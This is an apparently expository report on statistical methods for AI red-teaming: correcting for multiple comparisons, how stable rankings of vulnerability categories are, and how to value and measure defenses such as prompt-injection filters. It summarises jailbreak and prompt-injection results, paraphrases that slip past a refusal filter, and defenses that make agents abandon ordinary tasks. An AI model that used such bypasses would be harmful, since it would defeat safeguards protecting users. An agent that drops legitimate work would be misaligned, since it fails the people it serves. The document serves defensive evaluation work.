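The same study found significant differences between 14 of 21 pairs of models. It did not correct for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that the work was exploratory, but its results show how much correction and the choice of test can matter.

It used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the results from two independent groups and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Yes-or-no results have only two ranks, so the test amounts to comparing two proportions. All seven models received the same 250 prompts, so a paired test would have suited the data better.

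McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no results using only the prompts on which two models differ. For the 12-to-2 split in the earlier filter example, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 1.3%. That version is too cautious with small counts, so Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.7%.

The study doesn't publish results for each prompt, but its rates for each of five attack families, with 50 prompts per family, allow a rough estimate of what pairing would add. For example, Llama 3.2 3B (30.8% overall) and Phi-4 14B (20.0%) both refuse almost all direct requests, and both fail on about 60% of requests disguised with codes or odd spelling. Allowing for the patterns that they share across families lowers the p-value for this pair from 0.0055 to about 0.0005. The same calculation for all 21 pairs gives these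 counts of significant differences:

| Correction | Treating prompts as unrelated | Allowing for shared attack families |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 13 | 14 |
| Holm | 9 | 13 |
| Bonferroni | 9 | 11 |

Holm's procedure removes five differences from the significant results when the test ignores the pairing, but only one when the test allows for shared families. A full paired analysis would probably do at least as well, because models also tend to agree on individual prompts within a family. Much of the loss that strict correction appears to cause here therefore comes from using the wrong test.

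Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a biased measurement. A second judge in the study, a rule that searched for refusal phrases, gave Llama 3 8B an ASR of 16.8% and Llama 3.1 8B an ASR of 40.8%. The p-value for that gap is about three in a billion, which would remain significant after correction for any realistic number of tests. The main judge gave the two models ASRs of 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals that contained curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

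Testing the wrong hypothesis can also produce false positives. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examined audits that look for combinations of identities, such as gender and religion, that a model treats differently from what each identity alone would predict. In 150 datasets built without any such effects, a common method still flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations, because it tested whether identity mattered at all rather than whether the combination had an additional effect. Likewise, a significant difference between two measured ASRs may reflect only a difference in the judge's error rates.

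### Simulated false alarms

Arawjo used simulations to compare correction methods for small tests in which 3 to 20 models or prompts all face the same items. Power here has a demanding definition: the best option must differ significantly from every other one. For yes-or-no data, averaged over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000, the results were:

| Method | Chance of any false alarm | Power |
|---|---|---|
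| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical relations among hypotheses. If A and B differ, they can't both equal C, so fewer of the remaining hypotheses can be true together. The Romano-Wolf procedure resamples the items to estimate how closely the comparisons are related, and sets its rejection thresholds accordingly.

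All five methods keep the false-alarm rate well below the permitted 5%, mainly because a small number of yes-or-no results can produce only a few different p-values. Bonferroni's rate was 0.2% with 15 items and 3.8% with 1,000 items. The four methods that control the family-wise error rate differ by less than two percentage points in power, so choosing among them matters much less than adding goals.

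When some differences are real, Benjamini-Hochberg allows more false alarms than the table shows. The table's false alarm rates appear to come from simulations with no true differences, where every discovery is false and controlling the false discovery rate is the same as controlling the family-wise error rate. This is part of why the method seems to gain power with almost no increase in false alarms.

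Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. However, he considers Shaffer's procedure safer even with 30 or more items if any option has fewer than five successful attacks or fewer than five failed ones. This exception matters for good defenses, which may allow only three successful attacks in 100. Results from different vulnerability categories can't be paired, so Holm's or Shaffer's procedure would be the natural choice for comparing them.

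### When a missed vulnerability costs more

Strict correction reduces false alarms, but in security, missing a vulnerability may be the worse mistake. With 50 goals in each category, an uncorrected test has a 21% chance of detecting the difference between true ASRs of 30% and 20%. After a Bonferroni correction for 300 comparisons, the chance falls below 1%, so a team that acted only on significant results would almost never act on a difference of this size.

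Arawjo gives a milder example with eight prompts for sorting customer messages. With 20 test items, picking the highest score led to a worse prompt 43% of the time, but the corrected comparison could rule out even the worst prompt only 3% of the time. With 80 items, it could do so 97% of the time. (The last figure is probably flattering, because the test items came from the same 120 that defined which prompt was worst.)

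For rare harms, a single failure can also be more informative than a clean test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. One harmful response raises the odds of the higher rate by 54%, while a clean result lowers them by only 23%. For harms more common than about 0.13%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. Kaur adds that a reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of clean results can rule out that ability.

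If a model has given usable instructions for a weapon and a person has confirmed it, the developer doesn't need a p-value to start fixing the problem. Multiple testing is a problem for claims about rates, such as the claim that one category is worse than another or that a filter has worked.

For those claims, a team can separate discovery from confirmation. During discovery, it follows up anything that looks bad, with little or no correction, because a false lead only means running another test. During confirmation, it tests a few leads on new goals before spending money on a defense. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar division for red teaming, in which testers first search freely for failures and then turn selected ones into reproducible tests. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large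 Language Models* (2025) reports the discovery rate separately from how often a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials.

Testing in two stages can also identify more vulnerable categories with the same number of goals. Suppose one of 25 categories has a true attack success rate of 30%, the others have 20%, and a team wants to identify those above 20%. Testing 90 goals in every category, with a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests, would identify the 30% category about a quarter of the time. The team could instead test 50 goals in each category, keep the five with the highest measured rates, and test 200 new goals in each of those with a correction for five tests. Both plans use 2,250 goals, but the second would identify the 30% category about 60% of the time. The second stage's analysis must exclude the original 50 goals, because including them would reintroduce the winner's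 curse.

Most of the remaining misses happen at the first stage, when the bad category fails to reach the top five. A team can reduce this risk for the most serious harms by sending those categories to confirmation regardless of their first-stage results. It can also divide the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm unequally, for example by allotting 2% to weapons and splitting the other 3% among the remaining categories.

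## How stable the rankings are

Retesting the worst vulnerability categories on new goals shows whether luck inflated their attack success rates (ASRs). A team that uses a ranking to plan its defenses also needs to know whether the categories would rank in the same order if they were tested again.

### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same *N* items agree. It takes every possible pair of items and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and those they put in opposite orders (*D*):

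$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Without ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings put about 94% of pairs in the same order.

Spearman's rho uses *d*ᵢ, the number of places that item *i* moves between the rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Rho squares each change in rank, so one large drop lowers it more than several small ones. If the top category of ten drops to last and the others each move up one place, tau is 0.60 and rho is 0.45.

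A tester who has run only one test can create more rankings by bootstrapping. For each category, the tester draws from the original test's goals, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before, then recalculates the rates and ranks the categories again. After a thousand rounds, the tester can count how often two given categories swap order, or how often a category ranks first or among the top *k*.

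These measures can give very different impressions of the same data. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a test covers five categories with 100 goals each:

| Category | Successes | Resamples in which it ranks first | Resamples in which it is in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 52 | 58% | over 99% |
| Malware | 50 | 36% | over 99% |
| Privacy | 28 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Hate speech | 10 | under 1% | under 1% |
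| Weapons | 1 | under 1% | under 1% |

Fraud and malware tie for first in the other resamples. The average tau between the measured ranking and the resampled ones is about 0.92, even though the choice of first place is not much better than a coin flip. Tau is high because it gives all ten pairs the same weight, and nine of them are easy to order. Swapping fraud and malware lowers it only from 1 to 0.8, and with ten categories the same swap would lower it to 0.96. However, fraud and malware are nearly certain to be the top two. If their true rates were 52% and 50%, separating them with 80% power would take about 9,800 goals in each category.

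Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found a similar pattern when he ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, a task unrelated to safety. The bottom model kept its place in 99% of resamples and the next one up in 86%, but the middle four kept theirs in only 27% to 48% and the top two in 68% each. The model in first place had completed only three prompts. Sarkar drew one set of prompts per resample and scored every model on it, which preserves the advantage of testing them all on the same prompts. Vulnerability categories don't share goals, so a tester has to resample each category separately.

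### Confidence intervals for ranks

Bootstrapping tends to make a ranking look too certain because it treats the measured rates, including any chance differences between them, as the true ones. If two categories are equally vulnerable, one will usually have a higher measured rate by chance, and it will stay ahead in about 75% of resamples on average. In one test out of ten, it will stay ahead in more than 95%.

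Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, use significance tests instead. Their method compares an item with each of the others and counts the differences that remain significant after Holm's correction. If rank 1 is the highest ASR, the interval for category *c* runs from

$$L_c=1+\#\{\text{categories with a significantly higher ASR}\}$$

to

$$U_c=N-\#\{\text{categories with a significantly lower ASR}\}$$

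A 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error in each direction. In the made-up example, fraud and malware both have significantly higher rates than the other three categories but don't differ significantly from each other, so each has a rank interval of 1 to 2. Privacy, hate speech and weapons have single-rank intervals of 3, 4 and 5, respectively.

In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals contained the true ranks about 98% of the time, even when some models were tied. Bootstrap intervals contained them 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with ties. Ties matter when ranking vulnerability categories because several may be about equally easy to attack.

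These intervals have marginal coverage, meaning that each one has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A team that looks at the whole ranking and then picks the worst category needs simultaneous coverage, a 95% chance that every interval contains its true value. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes both kinds. For one item's rank, its method covers only the pairs that include that item. For all ranks at once, it covers every pair, so simultaneous intervals are usually wider. It labels a pair "resolved" if the interval for the difference between its two items excludes zero.

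The width of the intervals also depends on what the tester counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When every answer counted as a separate observation, the models' ranks were clear. When each subject counted as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth from the top. The ranks were clear again when each wording counted as one observation, so the models' order varied more between subjects than between wordings. A ranking based on every answer applies only to that exam, while one based on subjects can provide some evidence about how the models would rank on new subjects.

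They also suggest setting a margin below which a difference doesn't matter and testing whether the gap exceeds it. A team that decided in advance to ignore gaps under five points would not need thousands of goals to separate fraud from malware.

### Rankings of models

Most research on rank stability in safety testing compares models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* ranked six models by their answers to 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but half asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and half for an overall one. Half of the 12 also told the judge that it was an expert.

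The wording of the instructions changed the rates a lot. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of the variation came from rewording instructions of the same type. The models' ranking changed much less, because instructions that raised one model's rate usually raised the others' too. The average tau between rankings was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96).

The paper describes the rankings as moderately unstable and reports that some pairs reversed in most bootstrap resamples. But it counts a reversal whenever any two of the 12 instructions disagree about a pair, which gives each pair many chances to reverse. The published rates show how rarely the order changed in the original data:

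| Pair | Resamples with a reversal | Higher harmful rate under the 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | GLM 9, Sonnet 2, tied 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | Sonnet 11, Kimi 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% | Kimi 11, tied 1 |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% | GPT-4.1 11, tied 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2 | 16.5% | Kimi 12 |

Both pairs that actually reversed include Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was judging its own answers, though this may be a coincidence. DeepSeek's place as the least safe model is stable, since it had the highest harmful rate under all 12 instructions. MiniMax's place as the safest is less secure, since its order with GPT-4.1 reversed in about half of the resamples. The paper nevertheless calls both ends of the ranking stable, with reversals in at most 1% of resamples.

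All of these comparisons reuse one answer per request, so they don't show whether the rankings would hold if the models answered again. In a second experiment with three judge models, the average tau was 0.74. Each judge model had its own instructions, so the drop could come from the judge models or from their instructions.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, varied the requests as well as the judge. They collected 13 open models' responses to the requests in five safety benchmarks and scored them with all five benchmarks' judging procedures. The ForbiddenQuestions procedure labeled 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's requests unsafe, while the other four labeled between 12% and 45% of the same responses unsafe. They left the ForbiddenQuestions procedure out of the rankings because it barely distinguished the models.

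The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same places. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, and two models with their safety training removed always ranked among the four least safe. For models in the middle, the standard deviation of rank was between 1.3 and 2.6 places. One model, trained further on financial text, moved across nine places.

Part of this contrast comes from ranking itself, because a model at either end of a list can move in only one direction. Including models without safety training also makes the ranking look more stable than a typical shortlist would. Most companies would leave these models off, since they know without testing that such models comply with harmful requests. A customer choosing between two reputable models is more likely to be comparing models with adjacent ranks in the middle of the list.

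Changing the judging procedure moved the models' unsafe rates more (a typical standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than changing the requests did (9.9 points). Judging had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive.

The choice of judge can also reverse the ranking of two models from the same company. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

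*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models on five benchmarks, varying the prompt template, temperature, number of worked examples and scoring method. On XSTest, changing these settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models.

XSTest measures exaggerated refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. It doesn't measure attack success, and the study excluded jailbreaks. Five of the six orders remained with a narrower set of standard settings, and the sixth appeared only when the tests included a temperature of 0.7.

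An order needs only one combination of settings to appear, so the appearance of every order is little evidence of how often the order changes. To measure that, Li and colleagues counted the combinations under which each model in a pair scored higher, then divided the smaller count by the total number of combinations. The result is 0 if the order never reverses and 0.5 if the combinations split evenly. The highest figure for any pair was 0.29 on XSTest but 0.48 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, even though TruthfulQA produced only five orders. A reversal counts no matter how small the gap, and three models of similar size may be nearly tied.

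They also found that, under each of four combinations of settings, the models ranked in the same order on three random subsets of TruthfulQA, apart from one tie. This is weak evidence of stability because each subset contained 80% of the questions, so the subsets overlap heavily. The result on an 80% subset typically differs from the full result by only half as much as the result on a bootstrap resample does, and the result on a new set of questions could differ by more than either.

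### Rankings of attacks

Attack rankings can change even more. In the comparison of eight attacks by Nguyen and colleagues, tau between the keyword rule's ranking and the trained classifier's is 0.67. Between the keyword rule's ranking and the language model judge's it is −0.47, so the two rankings put most pairs of attacks in opposite order. Someone choosing which attack to defend against first would do better to ignore the keyword ranking than to average it with the language model judge's, because many of the responses the keyword rule counted as successes were only translations of the request.

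Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In one case, randomly scrambling letters overtook a specially trained attack after about 15 attempts per goal.

### Rankings of vulnerability categories

A team deciding what to defend usually needs a ranking of categories, but evidence about the stability of these rankings is the most limited. Category rankings can be unstable even when model rankings are stable. For example, a judge that too readily counts copyright attacks as successful may raise every model's rate by a similar amount, which leaves the models in order but moves copyright up the list of vulnerabilities.

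The judge-instruction experiment suggests that the ranking of categories can depend on the judge's instructions. Across 12 sets of instructions, the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 3.5 for cybercrime and 0 for harassment. Copyright averaged 17.5% and cybercrime 15.0%. Copyright's rate must therefore have been at least 39.6% under the loosest instructions and at most about 14% under the strictest, while cybercrime's stayed between 11.5% and 18.5%. Copyright would clearly rank first under some instructions and could fall below cybercrime under others. Many copyright cases are open to interpretation, such as whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. A similar problem affects the Garak scanner, where Erez and colleagues found high disagreement among judges in 22 of 25 attack categories.

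Two tests can also use the same category name for different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models separately within each harm category and checked whether different benchmarks agreed. The average Spearman correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other categories. A model's privacy rank therefore depended more on which benchmark the tester used than on whether the requests were about privacy. The disputed requests included questions about how data breaches expose private information, where some judges count any real explanation as unsafe and others require usable instructions.

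A correlation of 0.84 across only 13 models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.95, so small differences between categories mean little. The gap between fraud and privacy is large enough to take more seriously, and it suggests that a privacy score from one benchmark may not carry over to another. However, the study compared the order of models, not the order of categories.

Even with a perfect judge, a category's ASR depends on how difficult its goals are. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving students a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate test on hate speech, then concluding from the marks that they know more about adult content. They consider comparing categories clearly reasonable if the goals come from real users' requests. The comparison would then show which kind of harmful request the system fulfils more often in practice. Test-set writers rarely choose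 goals this way, and there is no standard method for making two categories equally hard.

In the 16-category comparison by Chu and colleagues, political activities ranked first for two OpenAI models, but only one of the category's ten prompts clearly asked for something that broke OpenAI's policy. Many of the others asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate or an audience. In the published examples, Llama 3 answered some of these by asking for details or giving a generic template. It refused the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-written messages. Removing the nine doubtful prompts would leave only one, so any attack that makes a single attempt would score either 0% or 100% in this category.

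Ten valid prompts would still have been too few. If an attack succeeds on 8 of the 10 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the category's true rate is 49% to 94%. Adding more attacks or target models doesn't solve this, because they all use the same ten prompts.

Some recent tests have even smaller categories. *SIR* (2026) divides 50 attacks on computer-operating agents into seven categories. Service disruption had the highest ASR on all three target models, at 100%, 75% and 75%. Its top rank is uncertain despite this agreement, because it is one of three categories with only two to four cases each. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from 30% to 95%. *SIR* warns that reliable comparisons need more cases. A safer finding is that data theft succeeded less often than deleting or altering files on every model, because data theft had the lowest ASR among the categories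 with at least ten cases.

Repeating a whole test is the most direct way to check a category ranking, but few researchers have done it. *AMT-X* (2026) collected the data for such a check by running its automated attack three times with identical settings on six models and seven categories. The attack fully succeeded in 28, 29 and 33 of 42 cases. However, *AMT-X* reports results by category only for the run with 33 successes, and says it did not verify whether the rankings it draws from that run held in the other two. With only six cases per category in each run, the rankings might well have changed.

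The closest thing to a direct test is in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which attacks AI agents through the files and scripts they use for a task. Its 155 cases fall into six risk domains, and a program checks whether the agent did the unsafe thing. After testing OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 on all the cases, the researchers chose ten from each domain and ran those twice more:

| Risk domain | First run, all cases | First run, chosen ten | Second run | Third run |
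|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context trust | 16 of 25 (64%) | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Agency scope | 13 of 25 (52%) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Data boundary | 14 of 27 (52%) | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit | 12 of 26 (46%) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Execution | 8 of 26 (31%) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 6 of 26 (23%) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The total number of successful attacks changed little across the three runs (25, 25 and 29 out of 60), but the order of the domains changed. Data boundary, which covers leaks and corrupted output, went from last place to second on the same ten cases. Memory and audit went from first to third. Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, is only 0.14 and 0.21 between the first run and the two repeats, but 0.83 between the repeats.

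A change in the model between runs could explain this, but results on the full set of cases suggest that the first run on the chosen ten was unlucky. The repeats' rankings match the first run's ranking on all 155 cases fairly well, with taus of 0.73 and 0.69. A team that had tested only the ten cases once would have ranked the data boundary domain last, even though attacks succeeded on more than half of the cases in that domain.

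Individual cases were more consistent than the ranking. The benchmark also has 30 narrower categories, each with two cases in the repeated set. In 16 of them, the number of successes was the same in all three runs. If every case had the same 44% chance of success, we would expect this in only about five categories. The researchers still do not treat these results as precise rankings, which is sensible with two cases per category.

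Even the 155 cases support only a very rough ranking of the six domains. Neuhof and Benjamini's method, with ordinary tests for separate groups, gives a rank interval of 1 to 5 for context trust and 2 to 6 for the knowledge and supply chain domain. The other four domains could each have any rank. The data can distinguish only the domain with the highest rate from the one with the lowest.

The bottom of the ranking looks more stable when the other agents are included. In eight of the benchmark's nine combinations of agent software and model, execution and knowledge had the two lowest rates. The top was less consistent, with context trust alone in first place in six. But all nine combinations faced the same 155 cases. If the attacks on execution and knowledge happened to be weaker, every agent would show the same low rates, and these domains could still be just as vulnerable as the others to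 stronger attacks.

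## From a ranking to a choice of defense

A ranking by attack success rate (ASR) shows which vulnerability categories are easiest to attack. To choose a defense, a team also needs to know how often people try each kind of attack, how much harm a success does, and how much the available defenses would help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt ends in harm, times the size of the harm. A defense mainly lowers the probability, so its value over a year is

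$$V(d)=\sum_c E_c\,S_c\,(\pi_c-\pi_{c,d})-C_d-B_d$$

*E* is exposure (the number of attempts on category *c*), *S* is severity (the average harm from a success), and the two π terms are the true success rates without and with the defense. *C* is the cost of building and running the defense, and *B* is the cost of blocking harmless requests.

The units of π and exposure have to match. If exposure counts single attempts, π is a one-shot rate, but if it counts attackers who each try 50 times, π is a rate for 50 attempts. Severity has to account for the many people who get harmful instructions but never manage to use them.

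### Where sorting by success rate goes wrong

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company faces these four kinds of attack:

| Category | True success rate | Attempts per year | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 70% | 10,000 | $10 |
| Phishing | 40% | 2,000 | $200 |
| Malware | 30% | 1,000 | $500 |
| Weapons | 2% | 50 | $1,000,000 |

It can afford one of four defenses. The cost column includes the harmless requests that each defense blocks.

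| Defense | Effect on success rates | Harm prevented | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright training | Copyright 70% to 65% | $5,000 | $45,000 | −$40,000 |
| Phishing filter | Phishing 40% to 10% | $120,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| General output filter | Phishing 40% to 20%, malware 30% to 15% | $155,000 | $60,000 | $95,000 |
| Weapons classifier | Weapons 2% to 0.5% | $750,000 | $140,000 | $610,000 |

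A team that ranks categories by attack success rate (ASR) would buy the copyright training and lose money, because the training hardly lowers the rate. The phishing filter works better against phishing than the general filter does, but the general filter also covers malware and is worth more overall. The most valuable defense targets the category with the lowest ASR.

The weapons result depends heavily on the severity figure, which nobody knows precisely. The classifier prevents 0.75 successes a year, so it beats the general filter if one success does more than about $313,000 of harm. People who disagree about the exact figure may still agree that it is above $313,000. Murray and colleagues handle this uncertainty by asking experts for a range for each quantity and simulating many combinations of values from those ranges.

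For the most serious harms, a regulator may set a limit on the risk instead of putting a price on the harm. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The best defense is then the cheapest one that brings the risk below that limit.

A defense can also reduce exposure by making attackers give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose red team records how many hours it takes to get harmful requests fulfilled. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long. Red-team members keep their accounts during the test, but every ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. A defense that only slows attackers down could prevent a lot of harm, even though it would look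 useless in a test with unlimited attempts.

### The cost of a wrong order

Regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice the team made. In the example, buying the copyright training instead of the weapons classifier has a regret of $650,000.

Most reversals in a ranking cost far less. Suppose two categories have true success rates of 26% and 24%, with equal exposure and severity, and the team can afford to eliminate one of them. With 50 test goals in each, it will pick the wrong category about 41% of the time, if it breaks ties at random. But the mistake costs only two percentage points. For a true gap Δ and a standard error SE for the measured difference, the expected regret is

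$$E[R]=\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Here it comes to 0.8 points. A wider gap makes a mistake more expensive but less likely, so the expected regret peaks at about 0.17 times the standard error. For two categories near 25% with 50 goals each, that is 1.5 points, at a gap of about 6.5 points.

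Bias can do much more harm than sampling error. Suppose a third category contains only harmless requests, and the judge counts every answer to them as a success. With a measured ASR of 60%, this category will come first in nearly every test. The team will spend its whole budget on it and give up the 26 points it could have gained, which is about thirty times the expected regret from sampling error. Testing more goals would not help. The political category in the comparison by Chu and colleagues is close to this example, since most of its prompts broke no clear rule.

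Errors therefore affect the choice of defense most when they change one category's measured success rate much more than the others'. Such errors can come from harmless goals, a judge that misclassifies one kind of response, or a template that suits only one category. Wrong figures for exposure or severity can distort the choice as much, and they can easily be off by a factor of ten.

An error that affects all categories equally can still change whether any defense appears worth its cost. If the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) stay the same, the measured reduction is the true reduction multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the weak Qwen2.5 7B judge from Gao's comparison, this factor is about 0.165. The phishing filter's reduction of 30 points would look like about 5, and its $120,000 benefit would look like about $20,000, which is less than the filter costs.

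### Measuring what a defense does

A low ASR with a defense in place doesn't show that the defense works. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injections. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defense, so the ASR was near zero with every defense, and no defense could have lowered it by more than 0.3 percentage points.

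The team needs to measure the reduction by running the same goals with and without the defense, using the same attack, template and model settings. The two kinds of run should alternate, in case the provider updates the model partway through. The goals should include earlier failures as well as successes, to avoid the winner's curse.

People should then label the responses without knowing which ones came from the defended system. A hundred goals, each attempted once with the defense and once without it, produce 200 responses, few enough to shuffle and read in full. Blinding works less well if the defense replaces blocked responses with a stock message, but those responses are also the easiest to label.

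If there are too many responses to read, a judge can label them, but the team should check the judge against human labels separately on each side of the comparison, because the defense may change the judge's error rates. For example, if a judge has a TPR of 97.4% and an FPR of 16%, and the true success rate is 30%, the measured ASR is 40%. A defense that stops no attacks but makes refusals easier to recognize, lowering the FPR to 2%, would reduce the measured ASR to 31%. A defense that cuts the true rate to 5% but produces garbled refusals, raising the FPR to 30%, would reduce the measured ASR only to 33%, so it would look worse than the defense that stops no attacks.

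*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a set of requests on which judges are more consistent. Using this set would reduce this problem, although a defense may do worse on the requests the set leaves out.

The test should include harmless requests too. Two of the filters that Ma and colleagues tested, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A third defense, DRIFT, limits the tools an agent may use, and it lowered Claude Haiku's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. An agent that drops its task at the first sign of an attack will have a very low ASR, so *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measures how often the agent finishes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

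The August 2026 audit of input-side defenses by Pratap and colleagues shows why the undefended run matters. They tested five defenses on each of six open models, using single-message jailbreaks. In 11 of the 30 combinations, ASR was higher with the defense than without it. The largest increase, from 24% to 38%, was for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses.

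That increase has a p-value of about 0.03, with no correction for the 30 comparisons, so it is suggestive at best. Some of the other increases can't have been caused by the defense. For example, Gemma 4's ASR rose from 0% to 5% with one of the five defenses, a filter for statistically odd text, which can block a prompt but can't make a model comply with it. This increase must come from variation between runs or in the judge's verdicts, and a second undefended run would have shown how large that variation was.

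The best defense also depended on the model. One defense masks parts of the prompt and has the model fill them in. It cut Granite 4.1's ASR from 56% to 28% but raised Phi-4's from 24% to 36%. Granite and Phi-4 were the two most vulnerable models under every defense. Pratap and colleagues conclude that choosing a safer model helps more than adding one of these defenses, but this may not hold for other attacks. DeepSeek R1 refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks, but attacks spread over four messages succeeded 75.7% of the time, even with a monitor watching the conversation.

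### Defenses that mask one another

The value of two defenses together is usually not the sum of their separate values. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time, and an input filter and an output filter would each stop half of the successful attacks. If the filters work independently, installing both lowers the rate to 10%. If they stop the same attacks, the rate falls only to 20%, and the money spent on one of them is wasted.

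Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, published in June, tested defenses separately and together on small programs that imitate a chatbot service. One version had a refusal filter that looks for phrases common in jailbreaks. Another had usage limits, including a limit of five requests per second. The full version had both, along with access controls on tools and a scrubber for passwords and personal data. A scanner sent 17 kinds of probe and counted the weaknesses it found:

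| Threat | No defense | Refusal filter | Usage limits | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaks of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits cannot detect jailbreaks or either kind of leak. They appeared to stop all three because the scanner sent its probes so fast that the rate limit cut it off before it found the weaknesses. When Maiorano sent a larger set of attacks slowly enough to stay under the rate limit, the usage limits blocked none of them. A company that later raised the limit for its best customers would reopen the data leak without knowing it. If someone switched off the refusal filter in the full version, the rate limit would probably keep the jailbreak count at zero, so the filter would look unnecessary.

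The refusal filter's result is also unreliable. It stopped every jailbreak in the scan, but only 4 of 20 in the larger set. When another model paraphrased each of those 20 in five ways, the filter stopped 5 of the 100 paraphrases. For prompts that try to extract the system prompt, it stopped 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 paraphrases. These samples are very small, and paraphrases of the same prompt are not independent. Still, stopping only 4 of 20 jailbreaks before any rewording makes the filter a poor choice.

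Maiorano also placed the full set of defenses in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the same block rates, and concluded that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. But a request counted as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal or an error code, so the test would have missed a refusal in Gemini's own words.

Testing every combination of *k* defenses takes 2^*k* configurations, which is 16 for four defenses and 1,024 for ten. Installing the most valuable defense, measuring again, and choosing the next one by how much it adds requires fewer tests, but this approach can miss two defenses that work only together. Maiorano suggests designs that test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

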